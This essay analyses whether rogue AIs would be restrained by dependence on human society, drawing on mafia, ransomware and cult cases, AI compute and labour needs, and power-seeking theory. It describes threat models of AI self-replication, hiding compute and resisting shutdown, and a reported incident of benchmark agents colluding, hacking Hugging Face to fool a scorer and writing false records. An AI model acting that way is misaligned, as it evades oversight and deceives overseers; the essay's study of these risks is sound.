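In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld most of the convictions Falcone had worked for. The Sicilian Mafia, Cosa Nostra, killed him with a bomb under a motorway that May and killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino in July. The state sent thousands of soldiers to Sicily, moved mafia prisoners into near-isolation and, in January 1993, captured Cosa Nostra's leader, Salvatore Riina. The bombings continued for some months and spread to Florence, Milan and Rome, where they damaged churches and museums and killed ten people. After further arrests, Bernardo Provenzano became the leading figure and ordered his men to keep out of the news. Cosa Nostra has not mounted a similar bombing campaign since.

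The Mafia's share of Sicily's economy can hardly have changed enough in those few years to explain both the bombings and the quiet that followed. Fear of the state explains the quiet better. Provenzano had seen what public outrage did to the organisation, and he had more to lose from another crackdown than any ordinary member. Italian courts spent years on allegations that officials had negotiated with the Mafia, so fear may not be the only reason for the quiet.

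Fear of punishment explains the bombings less well, because it deters escalation only if the criminal still has something left to lose. Riina already faced life in prison if caught, so killing judges could add little to his punishment. He also seems to have believed that terror would make the state give way.

#### Toxic waste near Naples

From the late 1980s, clans of the Camorra, the mafia of the Naples area, buried or burned industrial waste in the countryside between Naples and Caserta for companies that wanted to get rid of it cheaply. This was the clans' own territory, where they collected protection money, owned businesses and farmland, and brought up their children. In 1997 Carmine Schiavone, a former boss of the Casalesi clan, told a parliamentary committee that people in the area were at risk of dying of cancer within twenty years. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled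 that Italy had failed to protect the lives of residents.

The clans probably did this mainly because the harm was delayed, even though a simple reading of Olson implies that they should have been the least likely to do it. If a clan's discount factor is 0.9 a year, harm twenty years away counts for about 12% as much as the same harm today. A clan that will bear a tenth of €100 million in eventual damage then treats its €10 million share as a loss of about €1.2 million, which a few good waste contracts would cover. Much of the harm was also to people's health rather than to anything the clans could tax.

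Ordinary human ties didn't prevent the dumping either, although the victims included the clans' own neighbours and relatives. Perhaps the clans found it easier to ignore people who would fall ill decades later, from a cause no doctor could prove. The police were a weak deterrent for years, because the penalties for illegal dumping were light.

### People with something to lose

Most criminals hold no territory and bear almost none of the damage they cause. Some of them still have much more to lose than others.

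In 1957 the American sociologist Jackson Toby asked why some boys in poor neighbourhoods became delinquents while others nearby didn't. He suggested that a boy doing well at school risked his prospects as well as his freedom if he broke the law, while a boy who was failing had little to lose. Toby called what a person stands to lose by breaking the law a *stake in conformity*.

Toby's idea of a stake is about fear of punishment, and it explains why the same arrest might frighten one man and not another. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with criminals being hurt by the damage they do to society. A clerk who steals from a shop loses his job because his employer finds out, not because the shop's losses make the city poorer.

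A police experiment in Milwaukee let researchers check this. *The Variable Effects of Arrest on Criminal Careers* (Sherman, Schmidt and colleagues, 1992) reported on about 1,200 cases of minor domestic violence from 1987 and 1988. Police were assigned at random to hold a suspect until morning unless he could post bail, to arrest him but soon release him, or to give him only a warning.

Across all the suspects, arrest did not reduce later violence. Two members of the team, Lawrence Sherman and Douglas Smith, then separated suspects who had jobs from those who didn't. Arrest seemed to make employed men less violent afterwards and unemployed men more violent. The two effects roughly cancelled out, which is why arrest appeared to have no effect overall.

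This fits Toby's idea quite well. The police treated both groups alike, and arrest deterred only the men with jobs, who had more to lose. But only arrest was assigned at random, so the employed men may also have differed in patience, drinking or many other ways. Domestic violence is also very different from theft for profit. *Do Fair Procedures Matter*, a later paper on the same kind of offence, reports that similar experiments gave mixed results: arrest had no visible effect in some places, deterred some offenders in others and made some more violent elsewhere.

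The effect of removing the police is clearer. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested much of the Danish police force, and an unarmed watch corps took over some of its work. Robberies in Copenhagen soon rose from about ten a month to more than a hundred, according to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes. Fraud and embezzlement didn't rise in the same way. Andenaes pointed out that victims of those crimes usually know who did it, so a culprit could still expect trouble later.

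Robbers' stake in Copenhagen's prosperity didn't change when the police vanished, so it can't explain the tenfold rise in robberies. The war makes the exact numbers an unreliable guide to peacetime, but so large a rise is hard to explain without deterrence.

The same episode shows that most people don't need deterring, which is part of why a police force can control crime. Even if 200 different people took part in robberies each month, they were far fewer than one in a thousand of the city's inhabitants. Most people still didn't rob anyone, presumably because they thought it was wrong, cared what their families would say or had never considered it.

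### Ransomware gangs

Ransomware gangs lock victims' files and demand payment to unlock them. They are perhaps the closest human equivalent to a rogue AI living by theft, since they work remotely and can attack almost any country.

In May 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down a pipeline that supplied nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, after an attack with software from a gang called DarkSide. Drivers queued for petrol in several states. DarkSide said in a statement that "our goal is to make money, and not creating problems for society", and promised to check its partners' targets in future. A few days later it announced that it had lost control of its servers and was closing. American investigators recovered about $2.3 million of the $4.4 million ransom.

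DarkSide had much better reason to worry about American investigators than about its stake in the American economy, so that stake is unlikely to explain the statement. Investigators would not normally have given a single ransomware attack so much attention. The company Elliptic estimated that DarkSide had collected about $90 million in bitcoin over its short career, when the United States produced about $23 trillion a year. Even if all that money had come from American victims in one year, and had risen and fallen with the country's output, DarkSide would have lost about $4 for every $1 million of damage to the economy.

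DarkSide's choice of countries also suggests that something other than a stake in the economy restrained it. Its software checked a computer's language settings and left alone machines set to Russian or to several other languages of the former Soviet Union. The gang almost certainly operated from that region, where the authorities have often ignored hackers who attack only foreigners. It could have locked Russian computers as easily as American ones, and it had no meaningful stake in either economy. Patriotism might account for some of this restraint, but fear of the local police is a simpler explanation.

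Hospitals are a harder case. A team at the University of Minnesota estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 elderly or disabled patients covered by Medicare from 2016 to 2021. Many gangs have said they won't attack hospitals, but some of them have done it anyway. In 2020 hackers locked the servers of a university hospital in Düsseldorf, apparently thinking they had attacked the university itself. When the police told them that lives were at risk, they handed over the key without payment. A woman the hospital couldn't admit had already died after an ambulance took her to another city, although prosecutors could not show that the delay killed her. The hackers may have felt pity or wanted to avoid a manslaughter investigation, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

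A later case allows a better guess. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted the gang ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. The gang's administrator responded by encouraging its partners to attack hospitals, and American agencies reported that healthcare became its most common target. Hospitals were still as valuable to the economy as before, and attacks on them still caused patients as much suffering. The gang seems to have treated its earlier restraint as part of an understanding with the police, like those Schelling described, and to have dropped it once the police acted against it anyway.

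### A group that wanted society to end

Some criminals depend on a society they would be glad to destroy. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara, had about 10,000 members in Japan in the early 1990s. It lived off Japan's prosperity by running computer shops and restaurants, taking large donations and recruiting scientists from good universities. But Asahara taught that an apocalyptic war was coming, after which his followers would build a new world, and the movement began making weapons to fight in that war.

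In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five Tokyo underground trains, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. An earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto had killed eight.

A stake in society restrains criminals only if they value what they would lose. Aum would have lost its shops, donations and buildings in a ruined Japan, but Asahara did not value these more than the new world he wanted. Fear of the state did little to restrain the group either. Aum knew the police were about to raid it, and it seems to have attacked the Tokyo subway partly to disrupt the raid. Personal ties made the attack more likely, because the attackers were loyal to Asahara and to each other.

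Lack of means was the main limit on the death toll. Aum had tried for years to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in Tokyo but had made nobody noticeably ill, apparently because its strains were harmless or its methods poor. It built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne but never got it working properly. The sarin on the trains was impure, and the attackers released it by poking holes in plastic bags with sharpened umbrellas. A more competent group with the same aims could have killed many more people.

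### What carries over to AI

If a stake is what restrains predators, it will do little to restrain the first rogue AIs. The FDLR held back in villages that it alone controlled and expected to go on taxing. An AI stealing from companies across the internet would have no such control over its victims. Its position would be much like DarkSide's, however much it needed people to run the power stations. A stake might matter for an AI that controlled something like a port or a country's payment system, and it would then matter whether the AI could do without people, as the argument about rogue AI assumes. Even so, the waste near Naples suggests that such an AI might tolerate great harm if the harm came late or didn't reduce its income. The FDLR's behaviour in the forest also suggests that trying to drive such an AI out could make it more violent if it lost its steady income but could still steal.

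Fear of the state would apply better to a rogue AI, but only if people could identify the AI and take something from it. DarkSide operated successfully for months because the country it attacked couldn't easily reach it, and an AI hidden on servers abroad could have the same advantage. The AI would also need something to lose, and one that expects people to switch it off anyway has little to lose, much like Riina. The Milwaukee results modestly support Salib and Goldstein's remedy of letting AIs own property.

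Of the things that restrain people, their ties to other people are the least likely to carry over to AIs automatically. Byrnes and Barnett disagreed about whether people follow norms by nature or because they benefit from doing so. Copenhagen gives each view some support, because robberies multiplied there when punishment became unlikely, yet nearly everyone still committed none. Byrnes worried about a society in which nearly everyone would rob under those conditions. Whether a population of AIs would resemble that society depends on how developers had trained them.

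Aum Shinrikyo depended on Japanese society and attacked it anyway. A capable AI with the same aims might not repeat the cult's technical mistakes, so a lack of means would protect people less as AI became more capable.

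## How much rogue AI would need people, and for how long

For now, a rogue AI would depend on its host society more completely than any human criminal does. When soldiers drove the FDLR out of its villages in Congo, its fighters lived in the forest for years, whereas software stops almost at once without electricity. But some losses would affect a rogue AI within seconds and others only after years, and a small part of the population supplies most of what it needs.

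### What keeps an AI running

Suppose a large AI model takes up 5 terabytes. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so one copy of the model needs eight servers. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, that copy costs about $3,000 a day to run. The servers draw roughly 80 kilowatts, about as much as 65 American homes use on average. A much less capable model might need only a gaming computer.

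| Need | Who supplies it now | When the AI would feel the loss | What would end the need for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | Cloud companies, or owners of hacked machines | Within minutes, for the copies affected | Data centres that AIs own and run |
| Money | Customers or victims | When the next bill is due | Owning or stealing everything it uses |
| Electricity | Power companies and grid operators | At once, or when backup fuel runs out | Power stations that machines run, fuel and maintain |
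| Repair | Technicians | After days or months | Robots that can fix equipment, including each other |
| Replacement chips | A few firms, mostly in East Asia | After years | Automated chip plants with automated suppliers |
| Construction | Builders, miners and equipment makers | After years, and at first only as slower growth | Robots that can mine and build |

Electricity is the most urgent of these needs, but it gives people limited leverage. Data centres have batteries and often enough diesel for a day or two, and an AI spread across household devices would lose only the copies in the area that lost power. Cutting a city's power to get rid of the AI would also cut off hospitals and water pumps. A cloud company, by contrast, can close one account without hurting its other customers. But if the AI has equal numbers of copies at twenty companies, closing that account removes only a twentieth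 of them.

Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. That rate equals about nine faults a year for every hundred chips, though a restart fixes some faults. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed for good each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after six and a half years.

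A rogue AI could lose every chip plant in the world and keep running for some time if it still had power. It would have a reason to protect the plants only if it gave enough weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a loss six years away counts for about half as much as the same loss today, and with a factor of 0.5 it counts for less than 2% as much.

An AI could put off construction too. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, suggested in January 2026 that AIs without people might first make their own code more efficient, so that more copies could run on the same chips. Those gains would eventually run out, and to keep growing the AIs would then have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations.

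### Surviving outside a developer's control

A rogue AI would first need somewhere to run other than its developer's servers. In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a threat it called *rogue replication*, in which AI agents copy themselves and acquire the money and computing power to keep running. Researchers have since tested how well models can carry out the individual steps.

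The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on simplified versions of those steps, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 tests, while by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models did best at getting money and computing, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where an AI would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. It also had no evidence yet of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

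Models have since become much better at installing AI on servers they break into. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) found that the success rate for breaking into a vulnerable server and setting up a working AI there rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models, and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. Staying on a server whose owner is looking for intruders is harder, and there is less evidence that models can do it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that agents working inside AI companies could plausibly have started small *rogue deployments*, groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

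*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated even the laboratory evidence for autonomous replication "speculative". It found two suitable studies, which pointed in opposite directions. The review covers AI systems only up to mid-2025, so it misses the largest improvements. But Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically. The most realistic test of whether an AI can survive on the open internet would be to release one, so people will probably have to judge this ability from simplified tests until there is a real case.

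### Competing with lawful users

Lawful companies own nearly all of the world's AI computing power and can buy more of it openly. People disagree about how much this would hold rogue AIs back.

A rogue AI with money could probably get some computing power easily. Many firms rent out powerful servers and ask customers few questions. The AI could also pay people to buy graphics cards in shops, or to set up sham start-ups that ordered chips for it. If it split itself into dozens of groups that shared no accounts or passwords, catching one might not lead the police to the rest. Insurgencies and hacker networks have survived determined efforts by governments to destroy them in much the same way.

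Sceptics reply that a bigger operation leaves more traces. Stopping an AI from stealing money may be hard, but stopping it from spending the money on servers should be easier, because governments could make sellers check their customers. Both sides may be partly right, since rogue AIs could be too scattered to eliminate and still have too little computing capacity to become powerful.

Rogue AIs would find it hard to earn an honest living. Suppose a lawful company's AI can translate a manual with $1 worth of computing, and competition has pushed the price down to $1.10. A rogue AI that pays 50% more for untraceable servers spends $1.50 on the same job and loses money. It could make a profit if it were better than anything the lawful companies sold, perhaps because its developer had judged it too dangerous to release. Otherwise it would have to steal its computing or do work that lawful AIs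 refuse, such as fraud. Competition would therefore keep rogue AIs poor, but it would also push more of them into crime.

Rogue AIs' share of computing would depend on how fast everyone else's computing grew. Suppose rogue AIs held 0.1% of the world's AI computing, and each year they doubled it while lawful users multiplied theirs by 2.5. After five years, the rogue share would fall to about 0.03%. If lawful users stopped growing their computing, perhaps because governments had ordered a pause, the rogue share would instead rise to about 3%. A pause in lawful AI would therefore need to come with much tighter control over who can get chips.

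With 0.1% of the computing, rogue AIs would, like the burglar, have only a tiny stake in the host society.

### Running an economy without people

Even an AI with plenty of computing power depends on factories, mines and power stations. Cotra calls an AI population *self-sufficient* if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. In early 2026 she thought this might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. His median estimate is 50 years. He gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening.

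In one ending of *AI 2027*, a much faster scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, AI kills everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The authors later moved their date for superintelligence to 2034 and gave none for the end of humanity, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. They have since revised their dates again. The scenario illustrates how an AI might behave once it no longer needed people, but it is weak evidence about when that will be.

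#### Brains, hands and repairs

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about robots. Factories already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks their main problem is bad brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades with the right inputs.

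Lee's scepticism comes partly from watching simpler machines. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship, a company whose robots deliver lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. The robots seemed to work well, and he expected to see them everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since, but that still hasn't happened. He suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profit margins held the company back.

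*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) is closer to Cotra's view. Binder points out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, and later to do surgery and build undersea structures. A machine with fairly crude hands can therefore do skilled work if something intelligent controls it. He estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a person paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

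This calculation could change if robots needed frequent repairs or wore out quickly. By the same figures, a robot does about $5,000 worth of work in a week, so one that wore out after a week would lose its owner $25,000. Durability also affects how many robots an AI economy would have to build to stay the same size. To keep 100 million at work, it would need 10 million new ones a year if each lasted ten years, and 200 million if each lasted six months.

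#### How fast automated industry could grow

Binder assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work at a competitive price, and asks how fast industry could grow. He uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. If robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it could, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. Binder assumes no new technology, which tends to make his estimate of growth too low, but he also leaves out the rising cost of raw materials as the best deposits run out, which tends to make it too high.

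*The industrial explosion*, a forum essay, reaches a similar figure for robot factories but describes an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers. Better management, more productive workers and a larger manual workforce could together raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. People would be very useful during this stage. Binder also thinks factories might hire more people for a while, because investors would compete to build robots before there were enough robots to do the work.

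Neither estimate gives a date when AI would stop depending on people. Binder says nobody knows whether AI that can do all cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and the factories would take years to build after that. Electricity is one of the slower parts. In his model, generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, even with heavy investment. Utilities today already wait years for large transformers and gas turbines. Chips are also scarce, and Cotra thinks TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects in the next year or two.

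Self-sufficient AI wouldn't necessarily be rogue, because companies and governments would own the robots and power stations it depended on. But Carlsmith thinks a rogue AI might take them over.

#### The last few jobs

Automated industry could grow enormously while still depending on people. Binder argues that if people had to do one task in every twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen tasks could do the remaining one. But if that task were replacing worn-out parts in power stations, an economy that was 95% automated would gradually stop without people, so its AI would have an independence close to 0 rather than 0.95. Independence could stay low for many years and then rise very quickly as machines learned the last few jobs.

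If people disappeared, the AI would have until its equipment failed to learn any jobs it couldn't already do. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishing and leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. If a tenth of an AI's remaining chips failed every year, it would have almost three quarters of them left if it restarted the plants in three years, but only about an eighth if it took twenty.

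Cotra expects AIs to learn these jobs quickly enough. Chip companies would profit from training AI to do them, and a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Even so, it would need machines that could keep the electricity on from the first day.

### Which people an AI would need

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Lee agrees that the number is large, partly because the work is spread across so many places. If machines can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile that supplies something essential, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

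Suppose a rogue AI needed 40 million workers, about 0.5% of humanity, to keep it supplied with electricity and chips. Those workers would need farmers, doctors and builders, as well as children who would grow up to replace them. If each worker depended on four other people, the AI would need 200 million people, or about 2.5% of humanity. A patient AI would then have good reason to protect power stations, chip plants and the people who kept them running, but its need for electricity and chips would give it no reason to protect the other 97.5%.

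In a market economy more people matter, because chip plants also need customers. A $20 billion plant closes if too few people can afford phones, cars and AI services. An AI that bought its chips like everyone else would be worse off if a billion customers became too poor to buy anything. But an AI that controlled the plants could run them for its own use, without customers.

Even power station workers might gain very little from being needed, because in Mohseni's model interchangeable suppliers undercut each other no matter how much the AI depends on what they supply.

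For example, suppose an AI would lose $100,000 a day without a crew to run its power station. Any one of three crews could do the work, and each could earn $1,000 a day elsewhere. If the first asks for $50,000, the second will offer to do it for $40,000, and they will keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above $1,000. If all three joined a union and refused to undercut each other, they could demand nearly $100,000.

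Many workers are hard to replace today because of what they know, and AI could change that long before robots could do their manual work. Lee thinks that a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, it will be theoretically possible for AI to run a society by instructing people who wear cameras and earpieces. An engineer who alone knows how to stop a certain machine from ruining wafers can ask for a high salary. Once an AI also knows how and can talk anyone through the repair, she has to compete with everyone who can follow its instructions. The AI might still need tens of millions of people, but most of them would lose their bargaining power, though they would keep some for as long as demand for manual labor grew faster than supply, as it might during the building boom Binder expects.

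The suppliers hardest to replace are in the chip industry. They include TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Companies like these could demand a great deal from an AI that had to deal with them openly. But only the people who controlled the companies would have that leverage. Mohseni therefore argues that decisions about who controls computing also determine who benefits from AI.

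A rogue AI could avoid this bargaining as long as lawful users kept the industry going. If it rented servers through a sham company, it would be using chips that TSMC made for somebody else, and TSMC can't threaten to cut off a customer it doesn't know about.

### Signs that dependence is falling

Mohseni recommends tracking both how capable AI is and how much of the labour, chips and power it needs still comes from people. One could change without the other. For example, a model might prove difficult theorems while its data centre still needed a technician to change a fan.

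The most direct measure would be Cotra's number, which is how many people do work that AI systems can't do without. She wants someone to map the whole chain from mines to data centres, record what people and machines do at each step, and repeat the exercise as the number falls. If tens of millions of people were still necessary, a hostile AI would need the cooperation of something like a country. If it needed only a few hundred or a few thousand, it could get by with coerced or willing helpers.

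Power companies and chipmakers could also measure how long a plant runs normally after the staff leave. Two power stations might each employ only a handful of people, yet one might need somebody every day while the other could run untended for a year. The measurement would have to include deliveries of fuel and spare parts, because a plant with nobody inside may still rely on hundreds of lorry drivers.

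The useful figures for robots are how many there are, what they cost, how long they work between repairs and how well their hands perform. According to *The industrial explosion*, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double. If that time fell towards one year, it would suggest that robots were beginning to build robots, especially if the factories were not hiring more people.

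Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular. He expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines for most work and to hire people for the last 1% to 5%. If robotics advanced quickly but factories made few humanoids, he would conclude that people were still doing something essential. Cotra would count any automation that took over more of the work, though she allows that humanoids, or something more exotic, might be needed for the last of it.

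A rogue AI running on other people's computers could survive long before any factory ran without people, so its warning signs are different. They include how long its copies last while defenders try to remove them, how much computing it can buy without proving its identity, and whether it can replace servers faster than people find and shut them down.

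## What AI systems want, and how far ahead they look

Even a strong need for people will restrain a rogue AI only if it values what it would lose, which Aum Shinrikyo did not. The usual example of a dangerous AI is a paperclip maker that always wants more, cares nothing for people and plans centuries ahead. A real AI could have any of these traits without the others, and each affects its stake in the host society differently.

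### Four AIs and a port

Suppose an AI has secretly gained control of a port's payment system. It can skim $10 million a year for as long as ships keep coming, or it can empty every account at once for $60 million, after which the shippers leave for good.

A paperclip maker has an insatiable goal, so it can use every dollar. If its discount factor is 0.9, skimming is worth $100 million to it today, and it leaves the accounts alone. But it would risk the port on a scheme with a 50% chance of bringing in $1 billion, because the scheme is worth $500 million on average.

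Suppose the AI wants only to keep a telescope running, which costs $10 million a year. It would also skim rather than empty the accounts, because $60 million would last only six years. Unlike the paperclip maker, it would refuse the risky scheme, because it can already afford everything it wants. But if it wanted only to build the telescope, for a single payment of $50 million, it would have good reason to empty the accounts on the first day. Once it had the money, the port's bankruptcy wouldn't affect anything it cared about, so like any satisfied AI, it would have little reason to rob people or to protect them.

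An AI that cares about nothing beyond its task doesn't care whether shipping continues next year. If it needs $300 of computing for a calculation due on Friday, it takes $300 and probably nobody notices, but if it needs $50 million by Friday, it empties the accounts to get it.

People often call an AI's goals alien, which can mean either that the goals are strange or that nothing in the port can serve them. An AI with a strange goal can still have a large stake in the port. One that wants to make paperclips needs steel and electricity like any manufacturer, so people have something to offer it, and it wants to avoid the port's collapse. An AI that wanted the harbour to be silent would be much harder to deal with, because it would gain from that collapse.

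Thompson's superintelligence is a paperclip maker of this kind, so what it does to people depends on its patience.

### Why different goals might lead to the same behaviour

These differences would matter less if nearly every goal gave an AI reason to gather resources. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that nearly every goal would, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, because those aims would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists his examples: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Staying in existence matters because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it,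 "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, 2022).

Even the telescope keeper has some reason to avoid shutdown, because the bills may go unpaid without it. It may also want more than $10 million a year to protect against things going wrong. If a spare generator raises the chance of an uninterrupted year from 99% to 99.5%, it will want the generator, then a second one, and then perhaps guards for both. An AI with a modest goal will use modest resources only if it eventually takes the cost of further precautions into account.

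In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues turned part of Bostrom's argument into mathematics. For example, suppose an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes, one to each, in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, so staying on is better in the other 18. Staying on is better more often because it leaves the AI more outcomes to choose from, even if the AI has no special dislike of shutdown.

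Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = [(1 − δ)/δ] × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

δ is the discount factor, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in the state now, and *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can get from that state onwards. The average is over all the goals the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the fraction stops the total from growing without limit as δ approaches 1. In the example, shutdown has a power of 2.5, the average of the four values. Staying on has a power of 3.75, because the best of its three outcomes is worth 4 in 18 cases and 3 in the other six.

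The theorem extends this counting to much larger problems. Suppose the futures an agent can reach from state A include a relabelled copy of all those it can reach from state B. Then at least as many reassignments of the rewards give A more power than B as give B more power than A. Under further conditions, a similar result holds for actions, so keeping options open tends to be the best choice. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They wrote that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

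*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that would have led to good behaviour in training, because developers don't pick goals at random from every possible goal. It concludes that an agent with one of these goals is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But it assumes that training picks randomly among these goals, and that the new situation is very different from training.

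### Objections to instrumental convergence

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show not only that AIs would pursue power, but that many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

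He also doubts that counting possible goals reveals much about real agents. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but his values aren't mere luck, because his upbringing shaped them. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of reassigning his values favour a crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

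In one objection, Thorstad imagines Dreamland, a large network of states that an AI can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour going there, so developers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. A sensible AI would see little difference between Dreamland's states. But once we allow that, we can no longer predict that an AI will avoid shutdown just because shutdown is a single state.

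This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. It is weaker against Bostrom's original argument, which doesn't depend on counting, because money and time help with most of the jobs people give AI.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to criticise the thesis. According to Thorstad and *The Veto Variable*, he argues that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards certain choices but not guarantee any of them. One such bias may be towards keeping options open. But disempowering people might close off options by leaving the AI with fewer others to interact with. An agent biased towards keeping its options open also needn't be biased towards making them as secure as possible, so the telescope keeper wouldn't necessarily buy a second generator.

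*The Veto Variable* replies that its argument about people's ability to override an AI doesn't assume that the AI's desires are random. It derives the direction of the AI's incentive from premises about the AI's persistence. But it concedes Gallow's wider point that you can't predict behaviour from the direction of an incentive without also knowing its size.

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis that AI agents will pursue power by default. Often an agent can't rank its options by how much power they give. A port and a laboratory, for example, are useful for different things, but control over nearly everything would be more useful than either. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict an AI's behaviour better when the AI has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the thesis is a poor guide to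 the first rogue AIs, which will seldom have such a chance. Their good behaviour would then be only weak evidence about how stronger successors would behave.

Thorstad also thinks modern AI is unlikely to pursue a badly stated goal to terrible lengths. Russell once imagined an AI that gave everyone tumours to speed up its trials of cancer cures. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that language models understand what people want, but it doesn't show that they will act on it.

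### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Some tasks had mistakenly been made impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of those later attacked Hugging Face.

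OpenAI first said that the agents had wanted the test's solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack from outside the company, had expected the same, she writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that, days before the attack, the agents had already worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got their answers, and most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI apparently wasn't running that check.

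These agents were most like the AI with a task due on Friday. Their goal was to pass a test, about as bounded a goal as there can be, and they already had the answers. They kept going because they weren't sure the answers would count, much as the telescope keeper keeps buying generators.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another investigator, mentions some less common motives in a 2026 summary with the same title as METR's report. These motives included finding solutions to particular tasks and obtaining shared infrastructure or login details. So a narrow goal led some agents to seek resources, as Bostrom's thesis would predict.

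The agents' reasoning also weakens Thorstad's evidence from GPT-4o. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task. They seem to have understood the rule but given it too little weight. At least one agent took the rule more seriously, judged the activity malicious and decided to keep away from it.

Some agents risked failing their tasks, or ended their runs early, to collect information for the other agents. Cotra calls this "peer altruism". It gave those agents a reason to look beyond the end of their own runs, since the group would continue, but it did nothing to protect Hugging Face.

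According to Greenblatt, the agents rarely aimed to deceive people. A little over 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, but the ones the investigators saw were small tests that were easy to notice, and the agents meant to trick the scorer. Cotra still found the efforts worrying because people might read the same records.

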